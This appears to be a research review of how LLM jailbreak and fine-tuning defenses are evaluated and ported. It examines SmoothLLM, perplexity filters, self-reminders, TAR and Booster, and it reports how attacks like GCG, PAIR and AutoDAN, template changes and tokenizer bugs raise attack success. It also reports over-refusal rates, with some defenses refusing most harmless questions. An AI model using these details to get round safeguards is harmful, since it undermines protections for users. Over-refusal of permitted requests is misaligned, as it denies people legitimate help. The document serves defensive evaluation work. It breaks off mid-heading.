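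A search that scores each setting on a single run can also easily pick one that scored well by chance. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, two runs of an identical configuration kept 20% and 40% of their refusals after an attack. The gap between the paper's combined defense and Booster alone was 30 percentage points, not much more than the gap between those two runs. If 30 settings are equally good and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of the 30 scores will be, on average, about 0.10 below its true value. Noise of that size can't explain Booster's drop from 0.56 to 0.07, but many published differences between defenses are smaller than 0.10. Retraining the winning configuration with new random seeds, and reporting those runs instead of the original, removes this bias.

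### When a common budget favors some methods

A common limit can apply to training data as well as to search. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allowed each training-based defense roughly 1,000 samples. Besides Safe Unlearning, they tested Safe Tuning, which adds examples of safe behavior to ordinary fine-tuning, and Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. For Vicuna-7B, the table shows the average attack success rate they measured over 13 attacks, the rates for three of those attacks, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

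| Defense | Average ASR | GCG | AutoDAN | Jailbroken | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 82.0% | 92.0% | 46.0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Tuning | 56.8% | 78.0% | 88.0% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 44.6% | 14.0% | 85.0% | 44.0% | 7.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 14.8% | 10.0% | 18.0% | 42.0% | 20.0% |

Safe Unlearning is far ahead on average, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most effective of the three. The comparison shows how the methods rank at 1,000 samples, but not how they would rank if each had as much data as it needs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on many thousands of human comparisons, so the 1,000-sample limit could well have held Safe RLHF back. About 60% of Safe RLHF's total improvement came from just two attacks, GCG and SAA, both of which add an optimized string to the prompt. More varied training data might have spread the improvement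 across more attacks, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the amount of data. Training each defense on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 samples, for example, would show whether the order holds.

Familiarity may also have contributed to Safe Unlearning's lead. Several of the library's authors developed the method, and people who know a method well are likely to choose good settings for it without a formal search. The lead did not extend to Jailbroken, an attack that exploits conflicts between a model's training goals, where Safe Tuning did much better. Safe Unlearning also refused nearly four times as many harmless requests as the undefended model. If the three methods had been tuned to the same over-refusal rate, the gap in ASR might have been smaller.

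*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for making a model forget particular training data, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. It allotted each method 27 tuning trials "to ensure fairness", noting that tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. But the listed settings give 27 combinations for only five of the methods. SimNPO has 24, and GradDiff and IdkNLL have 20 each, from five learning rates and four values of one other hyperparameter. These differences are small, but they show that the actual search can differ from the stated budget.

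The criterion for choosing the best trial had a much larger effect than the number of trials. Dorna and colleagues selected the version of each method with the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness. They left privacy out of the selection because their privacy measures require a second model never trained on the data to be forgotten, which a developer would not normally have. Including the privacy score when ranking the selected models moved SimNPO from sixth to first and GradDiff from first to last.

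The privacy score measures how closely a model's behavior on the deleted data resembles that of a model that never saw the data. GradDiff had forgotten so aggressively that the two no longer resembled each other. The selection rule rewarded forgetting and did not penalize this excess. A milder version of GradDiff might have done better in the three-part ranking, so its last place partly reflects its tuning. Similarly, a defense tuned only for a low ASR could achieve one but have a high rate of over-refusal.

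### Does tuning overfit to the test attack?

One objection to tuning a defense against the test attack is that the resulting score measures how well someone can fit the defense to one known attack, while a real attacker can use a different one. The experiment with Booster and TAR-V supports this objection, since settings that worked well against the weakened attack failed against the full-strength one.

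Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the test material can be legitimate in unlearning because the developer knows exactly which data the model has to forget. Checking the model against those data, and trying again if it still retains them, is part of unlearning. This argument applies only partly to safety defenses. A developer may know which kinds of harmful answer to prevent, but not which attack someone will use to get them. Tuning on the harmful topics is therefore easier to justify than tuning on the attack.

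Leaving every defense at its defaults does not avoid the problem, because the original developers presumably chose those defaults with their own test attacks in mind. It is better to tune against several attacks and report results on others not used in tuning. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) offers some support from outside language models. It examines how training settings such as learning rate and batch size affect robustness to attacks that transfer from a substitute model and attacks that repeatedly query the target. The settings involve a trade-off between the two, but a search that scored both found configurations that were more robust to both than leading defenses. This approach has not been tested on jailbreaks or harmful fine-tuning.

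Evaluators should also search the attack's hyperparameters again once the defense is final. A defense may block the one attack configuration used in tuning but fail against a slightly different learning rate or training length. TamperBench does this kind of check, with 40 trials for each combination of model and attack.

### Is it fair to test a defense outside its threat model?

A defense may do badly on TamperBench without having failed at its own task if its threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do, describes a weaker attacker. Huang and colleagues tested Booster against fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful, while TamperBench's jailbreak-tuning attacks, which train a model to respond to a particular jailbreak prompt, used only harmful examples. T-Vaccine's low MMLU-Pro score may not mean that it failed at its own task either. Hossain and colleagues point out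 that the T-Vaccine paper measured usefulness after users had fine-tuned the model for their own tasks, so T-Vaccine may never have been meant to perform well before that.

How well a defense works depends heavily on who controls the fine-tuning. The survey of fine-tuning security places Booster and Vaccine among defenses for companies that fine-tune models for customers. Such a company can cap the number of epochs and the learning rate, but someone who downloads the weights faces no such limits. *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, reports that Booster's harmful score rose significantly as the attacker's fine-tuning grew from 10 epochs to 100, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. A higher learning rate also quickly raised Booster's score.

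These results show that Booster's published figure is not a safe guide for a developer who plans to release model weights. They do not refute the Booster paper, which made its claims for a narrower setting. Testing a defense outside its threat model is fair as long as the evaluator also reports a result inside it and draws separate conclusions from each. Tuning should also follow the threat model. A company that limits customers to 20 epochs should tune its defense against the strongest attack possible within 20 epochs, because settings chosen for an unlimited attacker could make its model less useful while adding protection it doesn't need.

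## Rebuilding prompt, filter and smoothing defenses, and why libraries disagree about them

Each inference-time defense has settings, such as a threshold, a list of refusal phrases or the wording of a reminder, that shared libraries fill in differently. Results for "SmoothLLM" or "a perplexity filter" from two libraries can therefore come from quite different defenses. Inference-time defenses still look easier to port than training-based ones, because there is no training run to shorten or tune and the code is often only a few pages long.

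### SmoothLLM: altered copies and a vote

SmoothLLM exploits a weakness in attacks such as GCG. As Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023), the strings that these attacks add usually stop working when a few characters change. The defense handles each prompt in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the model and collect the N answers.
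3. Apply a yes/no rule, JB, which gives 1 if an answer looks jailbroken and 0 if it looks safe.
4. Take a vote. The result V is 1 if the average of the N values is above a margin γ, normally ½, and 0 otherwise.
5. Return one answer, picked at random from those whose JB value equals V.

SmoothLLM returns one of the model's own answers rather than generating a refusal itself, so if most copies of the prompt produce harmful answers, the user receives a harmful answer.

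The defense can't identify where an attack string begins, so it alters the whole prompt. Robey and colleagues' GCG prompts for Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. With q at 10%, the defense changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string, which is often enough to break it. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose with no such fragile part, and a model can often still interpret them with one character in ten changed.

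The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If each copy independently has the same chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that the vote lets a harmful answer through is:

| Chance per copy | 3 copies | 4 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| 70% | 78% | 65% | 85% |

Using four altered copies of a prompt works better than using three because a two–two tie counts as safe. But if an attack still works after most alterations, using ten copies makes the model less safe than using one altered copy.

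### Settings that a SmoothLLM port has to fix

The number of copies and the type of alteration can greatly affect ASR. Robey and colleagues tried inserting characters (insertions), replacing scattered characters (swaps) and replacing a run of neighboring characters (patches). With two copies and 10% of characters altered, GCG's ASR on Vicuna was 13.9% for swaps, 19.1% for insertions and 39.8% for patches. With swaps and more than six copies, ASR fell below 1%. Later ports use different numbers of copies. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, used ten, while *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used four. The port in the PandaGuard library, published as panda-guard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, makes three by default. All three ports alter 10% of the characters.

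Raising q can increase ASR, as Robey and colleagues sometimes found when they altered 20% of the characters and used few copies. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and judges that look for refusal phrases count such a reply as a jailbreak. This suggests that their GCG experiments used this kind of judge. Altering characters can also make the model less accurate on ordinary tasks. With q at 5% and 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

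The JB rule is the easiest setting to overlook because the formula works with any yes/no rule. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content. PandaGuard's port instead counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "I cannot" and "As an". It therefore labels a harmful answer containing "As an example" as safe and the refusal "I can't help with that" as a jailbreak. If two of three copies produce that refusal and the third produces a harmful answer, the rule labels all three as jailbroken, and the random pick returns the harmful answer a third of the time. With a rule that recognized both refusals, the defense would always return a refusal.

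Results also depend on whether the evaluator scores the final answer with the same rule that the defense uses internally. If it does, every answer that the vote passes as safe also counts as safe in the results, even when the rule is wrong. Using a different judge can expose those mistakes and lower the measured effectiveness of the same port.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant meant to preserve the quality of ordinary answers, which shows the danger of porting a defense from the text alone. They raise γ to (N − 1)/N and, if V is 0, return the model's answer to the original, unaltered prompt. Taken literally, this undoes the defense, because V is 0 whenever at least one copy looks safe, and the model would then answer the intact attack prompt. They report about the same robustness as for the standard version, so they presumably ran something else. It would make sense to reverse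 the condition, so that the model answers the original prompt only when no copy produces a refusal.

The remaining choice is how to decode the model's answers. If the model always picks the most likely next token, as in Chao and colleagues' tests, the copies' answers differ almost entirely because of the altered characters, while random sampling adds another source of variation. A cap on answer length, 150 tokens in their tests, also limits how much text the JB rule checks.

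Even a port with the right settings can contain bugs. With batch processing switched off, PandaGuard's port overwrites the user's message in the stored conversation with an altered copy. A judge that reads the request from that conversation would then compare the answer with a garbled request.

### Perplexity filters, self-reminders, erase-and-check and guard classifiers

For a prompt of n tokens, a perplexity filter calculates this score and rejects the prompt if it is too high:

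perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Anyone reimplementing a perplexity filter has to choose the model that supplies the probabilities, the length of text to score and the threshold for blocking. Chao and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama-2-7B. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* scored windows of 16 tokens and set the threshold so that the filter blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. That filter blocked every prompt containing a fixed attack string, but none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts.

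The filter's threshold probably explains much of the disagreement about how often it causes refusals of harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the filter in AISafetyLab left the refusal rate at 5.2%, the same as with no defense. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured the side effects of 11 defenses on six models. Their perplexity filter led to full refusals of 12% to 20% of XSTest questions and 43% to 45% of ordinary user questions. The undefended models fully refused less than 3% of the ordinary questions.

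Sometimes a reimplementation shares only its name with the original defense. The "perplexity filter" that Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* scores prompts on features such as special characters and non-Latin letters, and does not calculate perplexity. It left ASR unchanged on both of their models, but that result is not evidence about filters based on token probabilities.

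A port of a self-reminder has to specify its wording and position. The reminder can surround the user's prompt or go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Gemma-2-9B doesn't support system prompts, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues left the self-reminder out for that model. Order also matters when a reminder is combined with other added text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) paired a self-reminder with worked examples of refusals. Applying the examples first reduced ASR by an average of 30.5% relative to the undefended rate, compared with 21.9% when the reminder was applied first.

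Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, which introduced the method, guarantees that an attacker who adds no more than a set number of tokens can't get a harmful prompt past the defense if the filter would have caught it without them. A reimplementation has to choose that number, the pattern of deletions and the filter. The original work used filters based on Llama 2 and on DistilBERT, a much smaller model, while Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard and erased up to 20 tokens.

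Repeated checks also increase false alarms. In the simplest version, which deletes tokens one by one from the end, a limit of 20 means 21 checks. If the filter wrongly flagged 2% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, the defense would reject 35% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

A guard classifier is a separate model that checks the prompt, the answer or both. Naming the classifier doesn't fully specify the defense, because the version, the threshold and the text it checks can all differ. In AISafetyLab, Prompt Guard, a small classifier that reads only the prompt, reduced the ASR of all 13 attacks to zero. In Luo and Han's tests, the average relative reduction with a Prompt Guard classifier was only 54%. The two studies cite releases from different years and used different attacks, and either difference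 could explain the gap.

### AISafetyLab's results on 50 requests

Zhang and colleagues drew AISafetyLab's 50 test requests from HarmBench, used Llama Guard 3 as the judge and measured over-refusal on XSTest. The table shows nine of the 13 inference-time defenses on Vicuna-7B, with each defense's average ASR across 13 attacks.

| Defense | Average ASR | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
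| None | 61.2% | 82% | 64% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Goal prioritization | 10.2% | 0% | 14% | 17.6% |
| Robustly Aligned LLM | 11.8% | 6% | 24% | 93.2% |
| Self-reminder | 21.3% | 12% | 18% | 17.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 23.1% | 8% | 38% | 99.6% |
| Aligner | 26.5% | 14% | 24% | 8.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 35.1% | 2% | 64% | 5.2% |
| Paraphrase | 37.9% | 34% | 66% | 3.6% |
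| SmoothLLM | 43.5% | 26% | 82% | 22.0% |

Goal prioritization prompts the model to put safety before helpfulness, and Aligner uses a second model to correct the answer. Robustly Aligned LLM randomly drops parts of the prompt and checks whether the model still answers.

SmoothLLM helped most against GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates hand-written jailbreak templates, cutting its ASR from 88% to 4%. But ASR rose for five of the 13 attacks, including PAIR. This is consistent with SmoothLLM's vote making prompts more likely to succeed if they still work after being altered, although some of the increases amount to only a few requests.

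Erase-and-check refused 99.6% of harmless XSTest questions, but AutoDAN still succeeded on 66% of harmful requests. Prompt length may be the reason. XSTest questions are short, so deleting up to 20 tokens can leave only a fragment, while AutoDAN's prompts are long enough to remain almost intact. Chao and colleagues tested several defenses, including erase-and-check, on 100 harmless requests and found no substantial increase in refusals for any of them. The 99.6% refusal rate is therefore specific to one port, filter and test set.

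### SmoothLLM across four evaluations

The table sets AISafetyLab's figures for SmoothLLM beside three other evaluations on versions of Vicuna.

| Source | Model | Attack | Judge | Requests | ASR without → with SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues | Vicuna | GCG | Probably refusal phrases | AdvBench, five trials | 98% → below 1% |
| Robey and colleagues | Vicuna | PAIR | Yes/no rule | JailbreakBench's 100 | About halved |
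| Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | GCG and PAIR | Llama-3-70B | 100 | Lower for both |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GCG | Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 82% → 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | PAIR | Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 64% → 82% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Vicuna-7B | Fixed attack string | StrongREJECT | 100, three runs | 32% → 5% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Vicuna-7B | Search over fluent sentences | StrongREJECT | 100, three runs | 74% → 65% |

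SmoothLLM reduces successful attacks in both GCG results with exact starting rates, but one leaves almost none and the other leaves 26%. The requests and probably the judge differ between them, and the model size and the defense's settings may differ too. The number of copies or the type of alteration could explain a gap of this size, since Robey and colleagues' own results ranged from below 1% to 39.8% when they varied only those. A stricter judge is a less likely explanation, because refusal-phrase matching usually counts more answers as harmful. But if the original evaluation also used its judge inside the defense, switching to an independent judge could raise the measured rate. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes, but running one port on both sets of requests with each judge would help considerably.

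The PAIR results differ in direction, possibly because of how the attacks were run. Chao and colleagues replayed prompts written for the undefended model, while *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* used an attacker that could keep rewording its prompts against the defended model until one passed the vote. That search started from the final prompts of the undefended run, so the fall from 74% to 65% probably understates what SmoothLLM would achieve against an equal amount of search.

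### What 50 requests can show

Some of these gaps could come from chance alone. A Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with an observed share, and it works better in small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. For an observed share p among n requests, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

GCG succeeded on 13 of 50 requests against SmoothLLM, an ASR of 26%. The formula gives a range of (0.298 ± 0.128)/1.077, or about 16% to 40%. GCG's ASR against paraphrasing was 34%, which is inside that range and a difference of only four requests. The AISafetyLab results therefore don't establish that SmoothLLM defends against GCG better than paraphrasing does.

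Sampling error can't explain the gap between 26% and the original 1% or less. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 13 or more successes in 50 would be less than one in a trillion. Sampling error also can't reconcile the PAIR results, because halving the undefended 64% would give 32%, well below the interval of 69% to 90% around the 82% result.

Adding requests narrows the confidence interval slowly. At a rate of 26%, an interval of five percentage points either way takes about 300 independent requests. Testing the same requests with and without the defense is more efficient, because differences in their difficulty then largely cancel. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 43 of 300 paired attempts succeeded only without SmoothLLM and 15 only with it. The ASR fell by only 9 pp, but if the defense had no effect, a split this uneven would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The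 evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the 300 attempts came from three runs on 100 requests and so were not independent.

### Self-reminders: from a 40-point effect to none

Results for self-reminders vary even more. The last two rows show how often a model answered an unsafe question stated plainly, without a jailbreak.

| Source | Model | Attack | Judge | Requests | Result |
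|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 13 attacks | Llama Guard 3 | 50 | 61.2% → 21.3% |
| Luo and Han | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 | Five attacks | HarmBench's judge | 100 | 18.1% relative reduction |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Mistral-7B | Disguised text, role-play | Refusal phrases | 20 | 50% → 10% |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Llama-3.1-8B | Disguised text, role-play | Refusal phrases | 20 | 45% → 5% |
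| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (similar safety prompt) | Vicuna-7B | Search over fluent sentences | StrongREJECT | 100, three runs | 74% → 75% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | None | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 7.5% → 3.0% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | None | GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 31.5% → 33.5% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues report 250 unsafe questions, but their percentages, such as 0.5% and 7.5%, correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 200, not 250. They seem to have swapped the sizes of XSTest's safe and unsafe parts.

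Luo and Han's 18.1% is the average of the relative reductions for each attack. The same formula gives a 62% reduction in AISafetyLab, so the way of averaging doesn't explain the gap. The number of attempts might explain it, because Luo and Han count a request as successful if any of 5 to 80 attempts succeeds, with the number depending on the type of attack. On undefended Vicuna, the success rate of even plain requests rose from 58% with 5 attempts to 98% with 80, so repeated attempts could hide much of the reminder's benefit. But the two studies also use different attacks, and neither varies the attacks and the number of attempts separately.

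Niloy and Rahaman's fall of 40 percentage points is based on only 20 prompts per model. Two successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 30%. They also warn that their refusal list missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, which made up at least 80 of the 472 apparent successes in their main experiment.

### One defense, different model families

The same ported code can work on one model and fail on another. On Llama-2, the SmoothLLM port in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* stopped lowering ASR once the defended and undefended models received identical prompts. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4 but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

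The effect of goal prioritization varied most clearly in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests. It reduced the share of unsafe questions that DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered from 18% to 7.5%, the best result for that model, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's share from 7.5% to 26%. With about 200 questions, sampling error can't explain the difference. A poor fit between the port and the model might explain it, because the same defense reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 81% to 8%. A drop that large suggests that the added instructions disrupted the model's answers or the way the evaluators read them.

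Niloy and Rahaman report a similar split for paraphrasing. With the defense, ASR fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise is two prompts out of 20, so it is weak evidence that paraphrasing makes attacks more successful, but the difference between the models is much larger. The target model also paraphrases the prompt in their setup, so changing the target changes the defense too. A port that used one fixed model for paraphrasing might give more consistent results across targets.

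### Rankings after counting refusals and cost

The ranking of AISafetyLab's defenses depends on how many refusals a developer can accept. If the limit is 10% of XSTest questions, only four of the 13 inference-time defenses remain: Prompt Guard, Aligner, the perplexity filter and paraphrasing. Raising the limit to 20% adds goal prioritization and the self-reminder, both of which have a lower average ASR than Aligner. SmoothLLM's refusal rate is 22%, which exceeds both limits.

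Zhang, Chen and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B show how much the ranking can change with the measure. "Unsafe answered" is again the share of plainly unsafe questions that the model answered, and the two refusal columns count full refusals of harmless questions.

| Defense | Unsafe answered | Ordinary questions refused | XSTest questions refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% |
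| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% |
| Goal prioritization | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1% |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% |
| Self-reminder | 27.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 54% |

Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, ranks first on safety and last on every other measure, though it ties with Intention Analysis on math. Goal prioritization offers the best balance on this model, but its results on Llama rule it out as a general recommendation. The low safety rankings of SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter are less informative because both target adversarial prompts, and these questions contain no attacks.

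The perplexity filter also shows why one test of usefulness isn't enough, since it had no effect on math accuracy but refused 43% of ordinary questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call rule-based filters of this kind "often the safest default" for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. That advice seems doubtful given the refusal rates they measured, at least at the threshold they used.

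The ranking of defenses changes again when computation is taken into account. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point out that defenses that avoid retraining often require more computation at inference instead. With SmoothLLM set to ten copies, for example, the model generates ten answers to every prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured an increase of more than 400% in latency and energy use on Llama-3.1-8B. A self-reminder adds only a few sentences to the prompt, and a perplexity filter needs one extra pass over it.

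Robey and colleagues justify SmoothLLM's extra queries by comparing them with the number an attacker needs. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, while SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 per prompt. But an attacker can reuse a string, while the defender has to run the extra copies on every request, including harmless ones. A port with three copies makes less than a third as many queries as one with ten, which gives libraries a reason to choose a low default even though it may weaken the defense.

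## Formatting prompts and generating answers: templates, tokenization, decoding and precision

Software wraps each request in a chat template, converts the result into tokens, and generates an answer under settings for randomness, length and numerical precision. The defaults for these steps differ between libraries, so a port that copies a defense's code exactly can still produce a different measured effect. A wrong default rarely causes an error message.

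### One request in two formats

Take the request "Name three rivers in France." Without a template, the model receives only those words, sometimes after a token that marks the start of the text. With Llama 3's template, it receives a longer sequence:

1. the start-of-text token
2. a header that names the user as the speaker, and a blank line
3. the words "Name three rivers in France."
4. a token that ends the turn
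5. a header that names the assistant as the next speaker, and a blank line

A language model continues whatever text it receives. The obvious continuation of the templated version is an assistant's answer, while the bare version could just as well be followed by the next question in a geography quiz. Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in the model's own template, so a model learns to refuse at the point where the assistant's turn begins. If the text marking that point is missing or altered, the model may not refuse. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reported that one stray character at the end of a template could be enough to prevent a refusal.

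The template's effect on attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model. In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) attacked five models with AutoDAN, using each model's default template and then a generic one. Switching to the generic template raised ASR from 14% to 68% on Llama-3-8B but lowered it from 90% to 80% on Vicuna-7B. Vicuna has had little safety training, so an unfamiliar format has less safety behavior to disrupt. A defense tested on Llama-3-8B could lower ASR by at most 14 percentage points under the default template and 68 under the generic one.

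The template also matters during training, for defenses that train the model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that using the chat template in training changes how safe the model is afterwards. It links part of the change to the "refusal direction", a pattern in the model's internal activations that accompanies refusals. Adding the original model's refusal direction back to models trained without the template lowered ASR in all three model families, though the test used only 40 harmful prompts.

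### TAR's first biosecurity checkpoint

The biosecurity version of TAR, a defense trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks, is usually tested on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The standard procedure gives the model each question without a chat template and counts as its answer whichever of A, B, C and D it rates most likely as the next token. The first TAR checkpoint scored about 25%, the same as guessing.

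Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template. The model then mostly wrote free text instead of starting with a letter, so they had GPT-4o and, separately, human raters identify the chosen option from the whole answer. The checkpoint scored above 45% with either method.

That comparison changed three things at once: the template, how the answer was read, and the start-of-text token, which only the templated prompts had. In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues used next-token scoring throughout and varied the template and the start-of-text token.

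| Model | Neither | Template only | Start token only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 56.5% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| First TAR checkpoint | 24.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 35.4% |
| Second TAR checkpoint | 28.1% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% |

For the first checkpoint, the template and the start token together added about 11 points, and reading free text added at least another 10. The template had little effect by itself, raising the score by 6 points without the start token and lowering it by 4 with it. The start token, which is easy to overlook, added 16 points without the template and 5 with it.

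The undefended model's scores help explain why the method of reading answers mattered. The template lowered its score by 15 to 23 points, presumably because its first token was no longer a letter rather than because it had lost biology knowledge. TAR's measured effect under next-token scoring therefore ranges from 47 points with neither addition to 15 points with both, and part of that range is a scoring artifact. The 45% result is harder to explain as an artifact, because Qi and colleagues counted a free-text answer as wrong if it contained no clear choice, so a model without the knowledge should have scored 25% or less.

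After this evaluation, TAR's developers released a second checkpoint, having removed many biology texts they had found in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. The second checkpoint stayed close to 25% in every format, including free-text answers, but it had trouble with harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 questions such as "What is microbiology?" and measured the answers' perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Many answers were gibberish, and the average perplexity was 16.4, compared with 5.0 for the first checkpoint and 3.8 for the undefended model. Adding the start token raised the second checkpoint's average to 91.6.

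The same token affected other tests of the second checkpoint. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was 24.9% without the token and 0.2% with it, while the undefended model scored about 55% either way. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, the checkpoint's compliance rate was higher than the undefended model's by 8 points with the token and 17 without it. For their main results, Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the token and reported the result more favorable to the defense, which prevents a formatting choice from making the defense look worse than it is.

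### The bugs that AdversariaLLM fixed

Formatting mistakes can also weaken an attack. *AdversariaLLM* lists corrections to token filtering, chat templates and batched generation, and reports that correctness fixes raised ASR by up to 28%.

**Token filtering.** GCG searches over tokens, but a user of a hosted model can only send text, and no text produces certain token sequences. If a request ends with the token "sun" and the attack string begins with "flower", a tokenizer with a single token for "sunflower" may merge them, and the model then receives a sequence that the search never tested. Earlier implementations checked the attack string separately and missed merges at its edges. AdversariaLLM tokenizes the whole conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for an earlier one. The difference is small on average, but it affected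 94% of the runs.

**Templates and special tokens.** Some model packages came with templates that differed from the developer's own, or with wrong end-of-turn tokens. Code can also omit the whitespace token that Llama 2 produces at the start of every answer, because the tokenizer does not add it automatically. GCG searches for a prompt that makes a fixed opening sentence likely. If that opening lacks the whitespace token, the search has to overcome the model's strong tendency to produce it.

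**Batched generation.** To answer several prompts in a batch, software pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. With one widely used generation function, batched answers differed from the model's answers to the same prompts run one at a time by more than rounding error would explain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two answers agreed on an average of 7.5 tokens before the function was fixed and 52.9 after. For R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, average agreement rose from 0.45 tokens to 110. Anyone who tested R2D2 in batches with the old function therefore scored answers that differed from its single-prompt answers almost from the first word. For Phi-3-mini, however, the fix reduced agreement from 54.5 tokens to 45.6.

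AdversariaLLM's 28% figure is almost certainly in percentage points. Beyer and colleagues, from the same research group, ran GCG against Llama-2-7B on 100 HarmBench requests and got an ASR of 63% without the whitespace token and 91% with it, a difference of 28 points but a relative increase of 44%. AdversariaLLM's figure also covers only GCG on Llama-2-7B, and a request counts as a success if any prompt tried during the search works.

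Most of the 28% gain in ASR probably comes from the whitespace token, and the figure does not measure all three corrections together. A stricter filter gives the attack fewer options, so it should lower ASR if it has any effect, and AdversariaLLM measured batched generation by matching tokens, not by ASR. An uncorrected port would underestimate GCG's ASR on Llama 2, but adding 28 points is not a valid correction for other attacks or models.

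On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Beyer and colleagues changed one detail of their GCG setup at a time:

| Setup | ASR |
|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template with system message, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Older token filter | 78% |
| Characters outside basic English text allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

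Here the correct template lowered ASR by 8 points, so correcting a format does not always help the attacker. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because with 100 requests a measured rate of 77% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 84%. The 30-point drop without the system message is too large to be explained by chance.

### System prompts

People often add system prompts to make models safer. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that a system prompt with safety instructions lowered AutoDAN's ASR on Vicuna-7B from 90% to 64%. This is consistent with the drop described above, which came from removing the developer's standard message, not a safety instruction. "With a system prompt" is therefore too vague a description for others to reproduce an experiment.

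If a self-reminder placed in the system prompt replaces the standard system message instead of extending it, the measured effect combines the benefit of the reminder with the effect of removing that message. On a model like Llama-3.1-8B, removing the message could have as large an effect as adding the reminder. The defended and undefended models should therefore use the same standard message.

The measured effect of a training-based defense can depend on the system message. AdversariaLLM gives the example of a model trained against attacks under one system message, which could appear robust but over-cautious when tested with that message, and less of both with another. A reimplementation should use the original message to reproduce the published result, and then test at least one other.

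### Greedy and sampled decoding

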